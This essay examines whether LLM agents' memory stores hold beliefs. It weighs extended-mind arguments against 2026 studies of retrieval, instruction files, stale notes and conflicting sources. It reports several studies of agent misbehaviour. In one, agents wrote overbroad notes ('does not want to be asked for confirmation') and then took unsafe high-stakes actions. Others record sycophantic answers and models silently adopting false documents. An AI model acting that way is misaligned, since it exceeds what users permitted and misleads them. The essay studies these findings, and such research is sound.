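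A change in behaviour is good evidence that the entry matters, but the absence of a change is harder to interpret. The agent might have ignored the entry, or it might have the same information from another source, as it probably does with the address of the Museum of Modern Art. It is also possible that the software never retrieved the entry. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express the effect of an entry m on the answer to a particular query as a product:

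$$U(m) = P(m \text{ is retrieved}) \times U_R(m)$$

$U_R(m)$ is how much better the answer is, on average, when the context window contains m instead of another entry. If the software never retrieves m for that query, the product is zero no matter how useful m would have been. Behnam and Wang found that the deletion test failed for this reason on 54% of the entries needed to answer questions in one collection of long chat histories, and on 67% in another. They solve this by reserving a few places in the context window for entries chosen at random with known probabilities, so that researchers can compare answers with and without an entry that the search would never have selected.

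The two factors roughly match the two halves of the question, whether agents consult their notes and whether they act on them. If an entry has a high $U_R$ but no chance of retrieval, the agent would rely on it if it saw it, but that doesn't seem to be enough for a standing belief. We would normally say that someone had forgotten an address if she could never recall it when she needed it.

### Finding the right entry

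How easily an agent can find an entry depends partly on how the store is organised. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) models a context window that takes in one page of a store at a time. If the store has N pages in no particular order, finding an item takes (N + 1)/2 page reads on average. With a tree index in which each node points to b others, it takes at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1. For 1,000 pages and b = 10, that is about 500 reads without the index and at most 4 with it.

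Mainen tested this by having GPT-4o-mini look up random codes in a store of 500 items, ten to a page. It read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with it. When he shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so the agent was evidently following the index.

The agent did much worse when the pages contained encyclopedia facts that it probably already knew. With 200 facts and a two-level index, accuracy was 27%, and in most trials the agent used up its allowance of text without reading any page of facts. Mainen attributes this to the model generating answers from its training instead of looking them up. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered every question correctly when the same 200 facts had a one-level index. Perhaps the extra step gave it another chance to abandon the search. The model, GPT-4o-mini,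 is also old and small. GPT-5.4 made no errors when Mainen repeated the random-code tests on it.

Otto has no other source for what is in his notebook, but a language model can also draw on its training, except for private facts like the office worker's address. The entries an agent is most likely to skip may therefore be ones it doesn't need, provided that what it learned in training is correct.

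Khan and Lipizzi tested recall of facts that the model could not have known already. In a short conversation about planning a trip, a user mentioned five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them. The model could see only the last four messages. Without a memory store, four models from the GPT-5 family recalled none of the constraints. With tools for saving and searching notes, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average.

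Each agent searched its store only once per run, as often as its instructions required, because they told it to search when the user asked for earlier information and the user asked once. The better evidence that agents act on their notes is that, in all 20 runs, the agent's answer included every constraint in the entries that the search had returned and none that the search had missed.

The agents' mistakes came earlier, when they saved the constraints. They couldn't see what they had already saved, so they saved some constraints up to four times in different words. The search returned at most eight entries, so the duplicates crowded out other constraints. When Khan and Lipizzi added code that silently skipped near-duplicates, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5. A model with no store did as well if it had to restate every constraint at the end of each reply, though this uses many tokens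 in a long conversation. In a later repeat of the experiment, the smallest model sometimes saved the facts and then never searched for them.

### Does speed make a store part of working memory?

Khan and Lipizzi interpret two of Otto's conditions, regular consultation and easy access, as a limit on access time. They estimate how many times an agent can afford to consult its store during one step of reasoning:

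$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

Here r is the time the step takes, c is the time for one lookup, and β is the share of the total time the designer will allow for memory. If a step takes one second and memory may use a tenth of the total, the agent can make about one 110-millisecond lookup per step. If the store is inside the agent's own program and text is also converted into embeddings locally, the agent can make about 950 lookups per step. A paper notebook takes seconds to consult, so Khan and Lipizzi class Otto's notebook as long-term memory rather than working memory. This fits Clark and Chalmers's use of it as an example of standing belief.

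Their main evidence is the experiment in which a slow store led to repeated actions. An agent worked through 24 security alerts, half of which were rewordings of earlier ones. Before each investigation, fixed code checked the store for a matching one, but the checks could take no more than 100 milliseconds per turn. Khan and Lipizzi varied only the delay:

| Added delay per check | Repeated investigations, out of 12 |
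|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 5 ms | 0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 |

The store returned the same answers at every speed, so the agent repeated work only because it had no time for some of the checks.

The experiment shows that a slow store can be useless to an agent whose designer has set a tight time limit. It is weaker support for the claim that speed makes a store eligible to be working memory. The designers chose the limit, and when they raised it to 500 milliseconds, the slowest store led to only 1.6 repeats. A simpler arrangement, in which the software copied the store's contents into the context window once at the start of each turn, led to between 0.4 and 0.6. The fast checks did better only because they could catch duplicates that arose within a turn. Khan and Lipizzi accept that eligibility is relative to how fast the agent reasons, but it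 also seems to depend on how the task is arranged. (Khan develops the store that they used as the fast one.)

Khan and Lipizzi also claim that an eligible store becomes part of working memory when the software is programmed to consult it. But the code that checked the alerts worked like a Claude Code hook, blocking repeated investigations without showing the stored entry to the model. The models themselves recognised only about 5 of the 12 duplicates. If the agent is the whole system, it did use its records, but only to find a match. A shop's till can check a card against a list of stolen ones in the same way, and few people would say the list is part of the till's working memory. Khan and Lipizzi say their claim is only about the role the store plays, and that measuring speed can't resolve Adams and Aizawa's objection about coupling.

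Mainen also thinks that an agent with an indexed store is a different cognitive system from the model alone, but he rejects the comparison with human working memory because the mechanisms differ too much. Khan and Lipizzi reply that they use "working memory" for a role in the agent's design, not for a human mechanism. The disagreement is therefore largely about wording. The order of events in the alert experiment is a better reason to hesitate over calling the store working memory. The working memory described by Sumers and colleagues holds information for the next decision, but the model in that experiment made its decision before the code checked the store.

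Other software gives the model the stored text to reason with. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that monitors the main agent and decides when to insert a short reminder into its context. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, describes some coding agents that load a folder's instruction file when they read something in that folder. In both designs, the model can combine the note with other information without having to look for the note first.

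### Stored facts

There is good evidence that stored facts affect a model's answers once they are in its context. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) used the intervention test to decide which entries to give a model. For each candidate entry, GPT-4.1 answered a question without the entry, with it, and with an altered copy. The method kept an entry if it improved the answer, and by at least as much as the altered copy did.

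The 87 questions were about long conversations, so the model could rarely guess the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, useful entries raised the score by 0.307 on average, while irrelevant ones changed it by −0.009. Misleading entries lowered it by only 0.033, but the model may still have followed them, because replacing one wrong answer with another barely changes the score.

The final answers scored 0.846 with this method, 0.839 with ordinary similarity search and 0.429 with no memory. By this measure, choosing entries by their effects was hardly better than choosing them by similarity. The method also needs the correct answer to score each attempt, and Srivastava gave it labels identifying the harmful entries. A working agent would have neither. These limitations matter less for whether stored facts affect the answers, because the benefit of the useful entries is measured by comparing answers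 with and without them.

### Records of past episodes and lessons drawn from them

Many agents store advice as well as facts. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents depend on what they have stored from earlier tasks. They used four agent frameworks, 13 language models and nine environments, including household tasks described in text, simulated websites and factual questions. They distinguished raw experience (step-by-step records of past episodes) from condensed experience (short lessons a model had drawn from such records). One lesson advised refining a search if it kept returning unrelated information.

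The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied or corrupted the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or replaced them with strings of meaningless characters. In each case they left the surrounding text alone, including the heading that introduced the material as useful experience. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

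| Task | Store intact | Unrelated records | Meaningless lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 78.4 | 47.8 | 77.6 |
| Questions needing several facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Questions needing several facts (Musique) | 48 | 47 | 45 |

The household figures are for a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B, and the other two rows are for a single agent running on the smaller Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, depended on records in a similar way in the household tasks. Its success rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the steps in records from the agents' own earlier work. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered factual questions, its success rate was 53% with the original lessons and between 47% and 56% with changed ones. There were only 100 questions, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

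Zhao and colleagues used a framework that stores only lessons to test whether agents rely on lessons more when they have nothing else. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of website, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols mostly made little difference. The agents may therefore have benefited from having some text where the lessons would go, more or less regardless of what it meant.

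Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes. Many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. Models may also favour what has just happened over retrieved advice. When the researchers estimated how sensitive the output was to each part of the input, the lessons contributed little, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers of the network. However, they made this estimate just before the agent's final action, when one would expect the current task to matter most anyway. Finally, in some tasks the model already knows enough to succeed, which would explain why neither records nor lessons made much difference on the factual questions.

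These results don't show that agents ignore their lessons, because the main measure was how often agents succeeded. Lessons could change how an agent behaves without changing how often it succeeds, or help with some tasks and harm others, leaving the average unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find the refund due on a cancelled order. It cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and incorrectly reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the details of a different order and correctly reported $365.42. Zhao and colleagues sorted many failures in which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them into distraction, reliance on wrong assumptions and jumping to conclusions. If the lessons caused these failures, agents do sometimes act on their lessons.

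If an agent refines its searches equally well after the note "refine the search" is replaced with a row of dollar signs, then it didn't depend on that note. Such a result is a serious problem for anyone who regards every stored sentence as a belief. The agent may well believe that refining a search helps, but the belief is not explicit in that entry.

The raw records did affect performance, but perhaps not by supplying beliefs. Shuffling the steps of a record removes none of them, yet it greatly reduced GPT-5.2's success. This suggests that the agents were using the records at least partly as patterns to imitate, which is closer to skill than to belief. We can't infer much from either result about an entry like the one for Mill Lane, which states a particular fact.

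### Instructions

Instruction files can change how coding agents behave without clearly changing their success rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. Files written by a project's developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Both developer-written and model-written files raised costs by about 20%.

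Much of the extra cost came from the agents following the files' instructions. They ran more tests and read more of the code. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Part of that difference may be because only some projects use uv, but agents also used more project-specific tools with the file present than with it removed. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, searched for the file and read it several times, although its text was already in the context window.

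Descriptions of how a project was organised had much less effect. Agents given one didn't reach the relevant files any sooner, which isn't surprising, since an agent can discover the layout by exploring the project.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reports similar results from 288 runs. Claude Code completed 53% to 56% of its tasks whether it had no context file, one that was always loaded, or a set of files it could choose to read. Codex completed 53% to 59%. Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed and found that the problem was the quality of the programming, not a missing fact.

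One project's file contained a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and this seems to have mattered. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times when the file was always loaded, and 1.67 times when it could read the information on demand. The comparison involved only a few tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. If the result holds up, the warning worked as a belief does, because it stated how long the tests took and the agent, which presumably had reason to save time, ran the full set less often.

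Agents' own notes can also have large effects. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note about this, and the software automatically loaded the note in later sessions that simulated high-stakes tasks. Without notes, the agents took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 66% to 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 35% to 58% of the time.

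The notes usually had more effect than a full transcript of the same conversation, although the two were about equal when the agent had to process a batch of items. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for lessons and records. The most likely explanation is the content of the notes. A capable model would refine a search even without advice to do so, but it almost never acts without asking for confirmation unless a rule forbids asking. Liang and colleagues also counted unsafe actions instead of relying on a success rate.

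Some of these rules look like statements of fact. Sonnet wrote in one note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". As a belief about the user, this was false, because she had said so only about a minor chore. Liang and colleagues judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than what the user had said. The agents therefore acted on notes that were often a poor record of what they had learned.

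## Do agents accept what they retrieve when other evidence disagrees?

When Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, she believes it without first deciding whether to trust her memory. If a stranger tells her the address, she may well wonder whether he knows the area. An agent treats its notes much like beliefs if it relies on them as Inga relies on her memory, and more like reports from somebody else if it first considers whether to trust them, even if it wrote them itself.

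Some philosophers think memory itself works like a diary. On this "diary model", a memory gives someone evidence about what she used to think, which in turn is evidence about what is true. Barnett (2015) rejects this model in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*. He describes a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed the murder, and later tells the chief of police without recalling the clues. The chief has only the detective's word for it, whereas the detective seems to be relying on a conclusion he already holds. Barnett argues that a memory and a diary play different psychological roles, and that this affects what justifies the beliefs they lead to. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, brings testimony closer to memory by defending the view that a speaker can pass on his reasons to a listener, much as memory is supposed to retain them.

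An agent's notes file is a kind of diary, and agents sometimes reason about it as the diary model predicts. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names that could change between tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it knew what one tool did because it had recorded this earlier, and it picked the right tool on its first turn. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that the names had changed again and decided to clear its saved list, much as a person can throw away a diary page they doubt but can't throw away a memory.

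If an agent gives up an entry because of good evidence against it, the entry may still have been a belief, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. Better tests are whether the agent accepts an entry when nothing counts against it, and whether its acceptance depends on who the entry came from.

### A stale note and a current source

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). They wrote 300 scenarios in which the model had to choose one of three actions. In half of them, the model could succeed only by using a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline. When that fact was out of date, the models followed it between 92% and 100% of the time.

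Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, which seems a little harsh, since the models had no sign that anything had changed. A human assistant whose employer had switched airlines without telling them would make the same booking. The result is better evidence that models accept a stored fact by default, as Otto does. When the store contained both the old and current values, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time, while the two larger models almost never did.

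In the other 150 scenarios, the prompt also contained the correct value from a current source. For example, a calendar listed a meeting in Room B, while a stale note listed it in Room A. The three larger models ignored the plain version of the note. The researchers then made the note more plausible in stages, such as by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. The 8B model followed the note 0% of the time at first, then 2%, 94% and 100%.

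To find out which features mattered, they varied four of them in all 16 combinations. The last four columns give the average change, in percentage points, in how often each model followed the stale note:

| Model | Followed plain note | Followed most plausible note | "Notes" label removed | Later date | Official-sounding source | Note placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19% | 63% | +23 | +26 | +13 | +22 |
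| 1.7B | 0% | 72% | +39 | +15 | +11 | −1 |
| 4B | 0% | 93% | +30 | +52 | +12 | −14 |
| 8B | 0% | 100% | +32 | +56 | +14 | −11 |

The note's date affected the larger models most. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry had nearly the same effect as dating it later. A separate test confirmed that the larger models read the dates correctly, so their errors may have come partly from reading more carefully than the small models did. Restoring the "notes" label removed the effect of the later date.

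The 8B model was not obviously unreasonable. If the calendar lists Room B and a more recent note gives Room A, the meeting may have moved. The note was misleading because the researchers had given it a false date. On this reading, the larger models weighed two reports and sided with the newer one, which is sensible. They were less sensible about sources, since someone with access to the calendar would normally trust it over an unexplained note.

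In a control that bears directly on whether models treat notes as memories, Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document and an earlier message. The 0.6B model followed it 31% of the time as a memory, 62% as a document and 22% as a message. The 8B model followed it at most 3% of the time in every form, so any difference between forms would be hard to detect. Calling the item a memory therefore didn't make the models more likely to follow it than calling it a document, and it seems to have made the smaller models less likely to.

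Listing the source and time of every item raised the 8B model's accuracy on conflicting items from 41% to 95%, and the 0.6B model's from 49% to 79%. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source did little. The researchers also let two models reason before answering, which didn't help, but they tried this only where the models had no other source.

These models are much smaller than the ones that run most agents today. The "calendar" was also fixed text in the prompt, so no model could query it again or correct the store. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results, but the effect of position reversed only in Qwen3.

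### Do stronger models weigh the source?

Stronger models don't automatically accept what they retrieve. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 episodes of hard tasks in which the retrieved text contained the correct, latest value, and the agents acted on it in only 30. In the other 25, they may have overlooked the value rather than rejected it.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, studied notes about the user's opinions. Suppose an agent has stored a user's remark that her school taught her the Great Wall is visible from space, and she later asks whether it is. The note may accurately record her schooling, but it is poor evidence about the Great Wall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most recent of the five models they tested, answered 74% of such factual questions correctly without a memory and 56% to 63% with one, depending on which of seven memory systems it used.

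An agent that answers "yes" may have inferred "this is true" from "the user was taught this", as a credulous listener would. Or it may be telling the user what she seems to want to hear, without necessarily believing it. Xiang and colleagues call the failure sycophancy, which suggests the second explanation, but a wrong answer is consistent with both.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, reported a much higher failure rate, with a median of 97% across 18 models, on questions where the user's stored beliefs should have made no difference. However, they had used a search procedure to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so this rate is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

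Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether agents treat a claim differently depending on who made it. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user herself stated a fact, such as that she lived in Seattle. In the other, the same claim came from a source that gave the agent no permission to act on it, such as a third party's report. The agent then received a note and a task, such as updating the user's profile.

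When the note contained only the claim, seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the action in 50.3% of the cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of those where they should have. These figures were bound to be close, because the note no longer showed which history it came from. Adding the source in words changed them only to 40.5% and 53.6%, so the models gave the source some weight, but not much. A separate label stating what the claim could authorise had a far larger effect. When the note had both the label and the source, the models took the action in 2.7% of the cases where they shouldn't have and 53.9% of those where they should have.

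This experiment tests whether the agent treats a claim as settled enough to act on, which is only part of believing it. An agent might be convinced that the user lives in Seattle and still leave her profile unchanged because it thinks it needs her permission to change it.

Agents also tend to drop sources when they write notes. When Zhan and colleagues had models summarise the histories in which the user hadn't endorsed the claim, the models left the claim out 74% of the time. When they kept it, they usually made it sound more authoritative than its source. Whether retrieval resembles remembering therefore depends partly on the entry's wording. "The user lives in Seattle" is like a fact whose origin a person has forgotten, while "A caller said that the user lives in Seattle" reads as testimony.

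General warnings don't teach agents to tell good entries from bad ones. When Zhan and colleagues added a warning that memory might be unreliable, both rates fell to about 26%. Xiang and colleagues found that a reminder not to let preferences override evidence helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash when they conflicted, but made it worse at tasks that called for the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" generally lowered its scores.

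### When the text contradicts the weights

Nothing in the model's weights contradicts the Mill Lane entry, but an entry about a well-known person or a popular programming library might conflict with what the model learned in training. Researchers have studied such conflicts for several years, mostly by giving models false documents. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) describes two findings from 2024. Xie and colleagues found that models were highly receptive to coherent evidence against what they knew. Wu and colleagues found that false passages could override correct answers, depending on how far the passage departed from the truth and how confident the model had been.

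Other studies found more resistance. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the results seemed contradictory because researchers were comparing different kinds of task. Five leading models followed the supplied text nearly 100% of the time when the task called for what the text said, and between 6% and 71% of the time when it called for their own knowledge. Much of the apparent persuasion may therefore come from how models interpret the task.

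Lai and Huang's experiment shows how much the wording of an instruction can matter. They asked models questions about news events, first without a passage, to find out what each model knew, and then with a passage containing a false answer. For events before the models' training ended, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time when told to use both sources and give the answer it believed correct. When told to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline to answer, it adopted the false answer 74.8% of the time. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 87.0%. The second instruction puts the passage ahead of the model's own knowledge, even though it sounds more cautious. A different instruction, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge, restored most of the correct answers that had been lost.

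GPT-5.1 gave the right answers again because its weights never changed. It still had the information for the right answer while it was giving the false one. If it had come to believe the passage, we would need to explain why a different instruction would have made it answer correctly again.

More recent models also tend to accept the document's answer. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that each could reliably answer unaided. When given a convincing document that supported a wrong answer, the models mostly chose that answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

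Luo and colleagues separate silent adoption, where the model follows the document without mentioning a problem, from flagged adoption, where it points out the conflict and follows the document anyway. A model that took the document's claim as true would probably adopt it silently, but a model might also do so because it assumed the question was about the document. Flagged adoption looks more like a lawyer arguing from her client's account without being convinced by it. An agent could similarly use an entry in its notes for a task without believing it.

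### Shifts that no sentence explains

Most of these experiments put one claim against another. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead studied how talking and reading at length affect a model. They recorded the model's answers to moral, safety or political questions and its choices in tasks where each option implied a view. They then had the model debate another model, undergo persuasion, read long texts or do research, and tested it again.

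After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated view in 24.9% and its actions in 40.0%. Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed the most stated political views, at 27.2%, and changed 23.3% of its actions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its views and 25.6% of its actions. When GPT-5 did its own research, it changed only 1.7% of its stated views but 9.9% of its actions.

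Some of these changes may be due to chance, and the totals don't show whether a model's stated views and its actions changed on the same topics. For example, the two percentages could match even if Grok 4's stated views changed on gun control and its actions changed on plastics. The models are also now more than a year old, and the changes took place in their context windows. Unless the software saved the text or a summary of it, the next conversation would start from the original views.

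Geng and colleagues also tried to find which sentences caused the shifts. They redacted up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, but this had no consistent effect. On conservative texts, 90% of Grok 4's answers shifted with the full text and between 83% and 90% with the redacted versions. The test covered only ten topics, and it chose sentences by similarity, which is a crude guide to relevance. But if the finding is right, a model can acquire a political view from a long text without relying on any particular sentence that states it. The text would then have caused the view without containing it as an explicit belief.

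### When the file, the answer and the action disagree

Suppose an agent's file still lists a worker's office on Mill Lane, but an email in its context window states that she has moved to Quarry Road. When she asks where her office is, the agent answers Quarry Road, but it then sends her parcel to Mill Lane. It is unclear which address the agent believes, because its action contradicts its answer.

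A dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel would judge what the agent believes by its overall dispositions, giving the file no special weight. The agent has some dispositions of someone who believes the office is on Quarry Road and some of someone who believes it is on Mill Lane. If this mix persists, there may be no further fact about which address it believes is right, as with a person who sincerely says that her office has moved but keeps driving to the old one. If instead the agent mislabels one parcel but gets nearly everything else right, it believes the office is on Quarry Road and made a slip.

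A representationalist such as Fodor would ask which stored sentence controls which behavior. The agent might have two conflicting beliefs, one controlling its answers and the other its labels. Or it might believe only the email, while a routine that doesn't involve belief puts the old address on the label. Editing the file and running both tasks again would show whether the entry controls the label. But even a mail-merge program can print an address from a file, so this wouldn't show whether the agent also reasons from the entry, for instance when it plans a visit.

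The two views differ most over the kind of change that Geng and colleagues found. A dispositionalist can say that a model's belief changed as soon as its answers and actions changed together, wherever the change came from. A representationalist has to find a representation that carries the new belief, and if no sentence in the text does, she has to look in the model's activations.

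## When one stored fact changes, do the facts that depend on it change?

Waldo has an unreliable memory, so he writes down anything he thinks he may forget. One page of his notebook gives the museum's address, and another reads "The museum café makes a good latte". Then he hears that builders have torn down the museum, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he had kept the remark about the café in his head, he would presumably have dropped it or changed it to the past tense, but the sentence in the notebook stays the same.

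Weiskopf invented Waldo in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* to argue that notebooks like this don't contain beliefs, because their entries lack the informational integration that beliefs normally have. Someone who believes that Sam and Max are married usually assumes they share an address, and expects one of them to move out if they divorce. We rely on such connections between beliefs when we predict what other people will think. If you hear that a friend has moved to another state, you stop assuming her old phone number works, but your address book still lists it.

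In Weiskopf's other case, both facts are in Otto's notebook. Page 10 gives the museum's address as 53rd Street, and page 20 records its demolition. Writing the second entry did not change the first. If both entries are standing beliefs, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists, a contradiction he would notice at once if he saw the entries side by side.

One could accept this and call Otto irrational. Weiskopf thinks that would make the word "belief" much less useful, because we couldn't say what a person with those two beliefs would do or infer. The problem also gets worse as a notebook grows and becomes more useful, because its owner is less likely to remember an old entry that a new one affects.

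People can be stubborn about their beliefs too, but Weiskopf's condition allows for this. It describes the typical case and covers only information that the believer takes to be relevant, so a fanatic who thinks nothing could count against her belief still has the belief.

Weiskopf also concedes that it makes no difference how the updating happens, and this concession matters a great deal for agents. If Waldo went through every page each time he wrote a new sentence and corrected whatever the sentence affected, his notebook could contain beliefs. Weiskopf doubts that anybody does this. He thinks a better candidate is Wanda, an imaginary woman whose electronic memory device is wired into her brain and continuously integrated with her other memories.

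Going through every page would exhaust Waldo, but software can do it without tiring. Researchers can test whether an agent or its software finds the note about parking on Mill Lane after the office address changes.

### A cyclist with a broken leg

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a set of tests published in May, came close to testing Weiskopf's condition directly. In their main example, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later the same user mentions breaking a leg while playing basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but anyone planning the user's commute should realise that the bike is out of the question for now. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. Given common knowledge, the new message rules out something the agent had reason to believe, yet nobody has explicitly withdrawn it. (In Hu and Ramachandran's experiments,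 by contrast, a current source openly contradicted the stale note.)

They distinguish two kinds of implicit conflict. In a co-referential conflict, both messages are about the same attribute of the user. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when the broken leg undermines the belief about the commute. Waldo's café is also a propagated conflict.

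Another of their examples of a propagated conflict fits Weiskopf's condition less well. A user who lived in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The scorpion is a clue that the user has moved, but it didn't make the old address wrong. A person who doesn't know where bark scorpions live could miss that clue, so some of these scenarios may test the ability to draw inferences from clues more than integration.

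There are 400 scenarios, half of each kind, which language models wrote and human experts checked and edited. Chao and colleagues hid the two messages in a history of unrelated conversations up to 150,000 tokens long, then asked three questions about each scenario:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bike.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
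- An open request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan for this week.

These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| System | Same attribute: direct | Same attribute: false premise | Same attribute: open | Dependent attribute: direct | Dependent attribute: false premise | Dependent attribute: open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
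| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

The first four rows show models that had the conversations in their context windows, although some irrelevant conversations were left out for GPT-4o-mini because its window is smaller. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, both running on GPT-4o-mini. Chao and colleagues proposed CUPMEM as a remedy.

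Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the plain models. It was right 92% of the time when asked directly about a change in the same attribute, but only 14% of the time when a question presupposed something that a dependent change had undone. The 14% probably understates how well it updated its beliefs. A model that writes a maintenance plan for the bike may only be following instructions, and someone with a broken leg might still want the bike looked after. People go along with false premises too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. The open requests seem a better test of belief, because their wording doesn't suggest the old fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 55% of those correctly when the change was a dependent one.

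Chao and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, in two Qwen models. They found little sign that the models connected the new conversation with the old one while reading it. When processing the question, the models drew on both conversations, and their answers to open requests tended to be correct when they attended more to the new one. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that these models resolve such conflicts, if at all, when asked a question.

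The results for LightMem are closer to Otto's two pages. When LightMem adds an entry, it looks up similar old ones and has a model judge whether they need updating. In 60.5% of cases, the three entries it recalled included the one that the new message had undermined. The model judged that only 3.3% of those undermined entries needed an update, so nearly all of them stayed in the store beside the new information. Later searches often retrieved the new information too, but LightMem still failed on 79% of the open requests where they did.

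### Revising the store when news arrives

CUPMEM checks its old entries whenever it writes new ones. After each conversation, a model picks out anything that suggests the user's circumstances have changed. For each old entry that might be affected, the model decides whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown.

The software also has to find the entries that might be affected. It files every entry under a fixed scheme of topics, such as health or routine, and a model predicts which other topics a change is likely to affect. For a broken leg, it would check entries about commuting as well as health. It also adds some candidates from a search of the whole store.

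The software lets the model answer questions using only entries still marked as current, though stale entries can serve as history. If a question is based on a stale entry, the software blocks that premise and supplies the current facts.

With these steps, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, and its scores on false premises rose from zero to 78% and 75%. But it handled only 32% of open requests correctly when the same attribute had changed, and 43% when a dependent attribute had changed. The entries were reasonably well integrated with one another but not with the agent's planning, so the store could be right about the leg while the commuting plan still included the bike.

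GPT-4o-mini may have been part of the problem, since it is a small, old model. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the dependent-change scenarios to a setting where an agent leaves a team, the others change the shared plans, and the agent comes back. On a small subset, CUPMEM running on a larger Qwen model scored 81% overall and 75% on open requests. Their own method, also called TRACE, checks a returning agent's old entries against what happened in its absence. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 70% to 89% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 22% to 54%. The setting is too different for a direct comparison with Chao and colleagues' scores, but the model seems to matter about as much as the memory system.

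Direct changes to a single fact are much easier to handle. *TEPA* (2026) reports that software that replaced each fact's old value with the latest one answered 89% of questions correctly, the same as a more elaborate method. Software that kept every value answered 58% correctly. An agent whose notes file lists one office address therefore needs little more than a rule to overwrite it. The parking note is harder to update because the message about the move doesn't indicate that the note needs to change.

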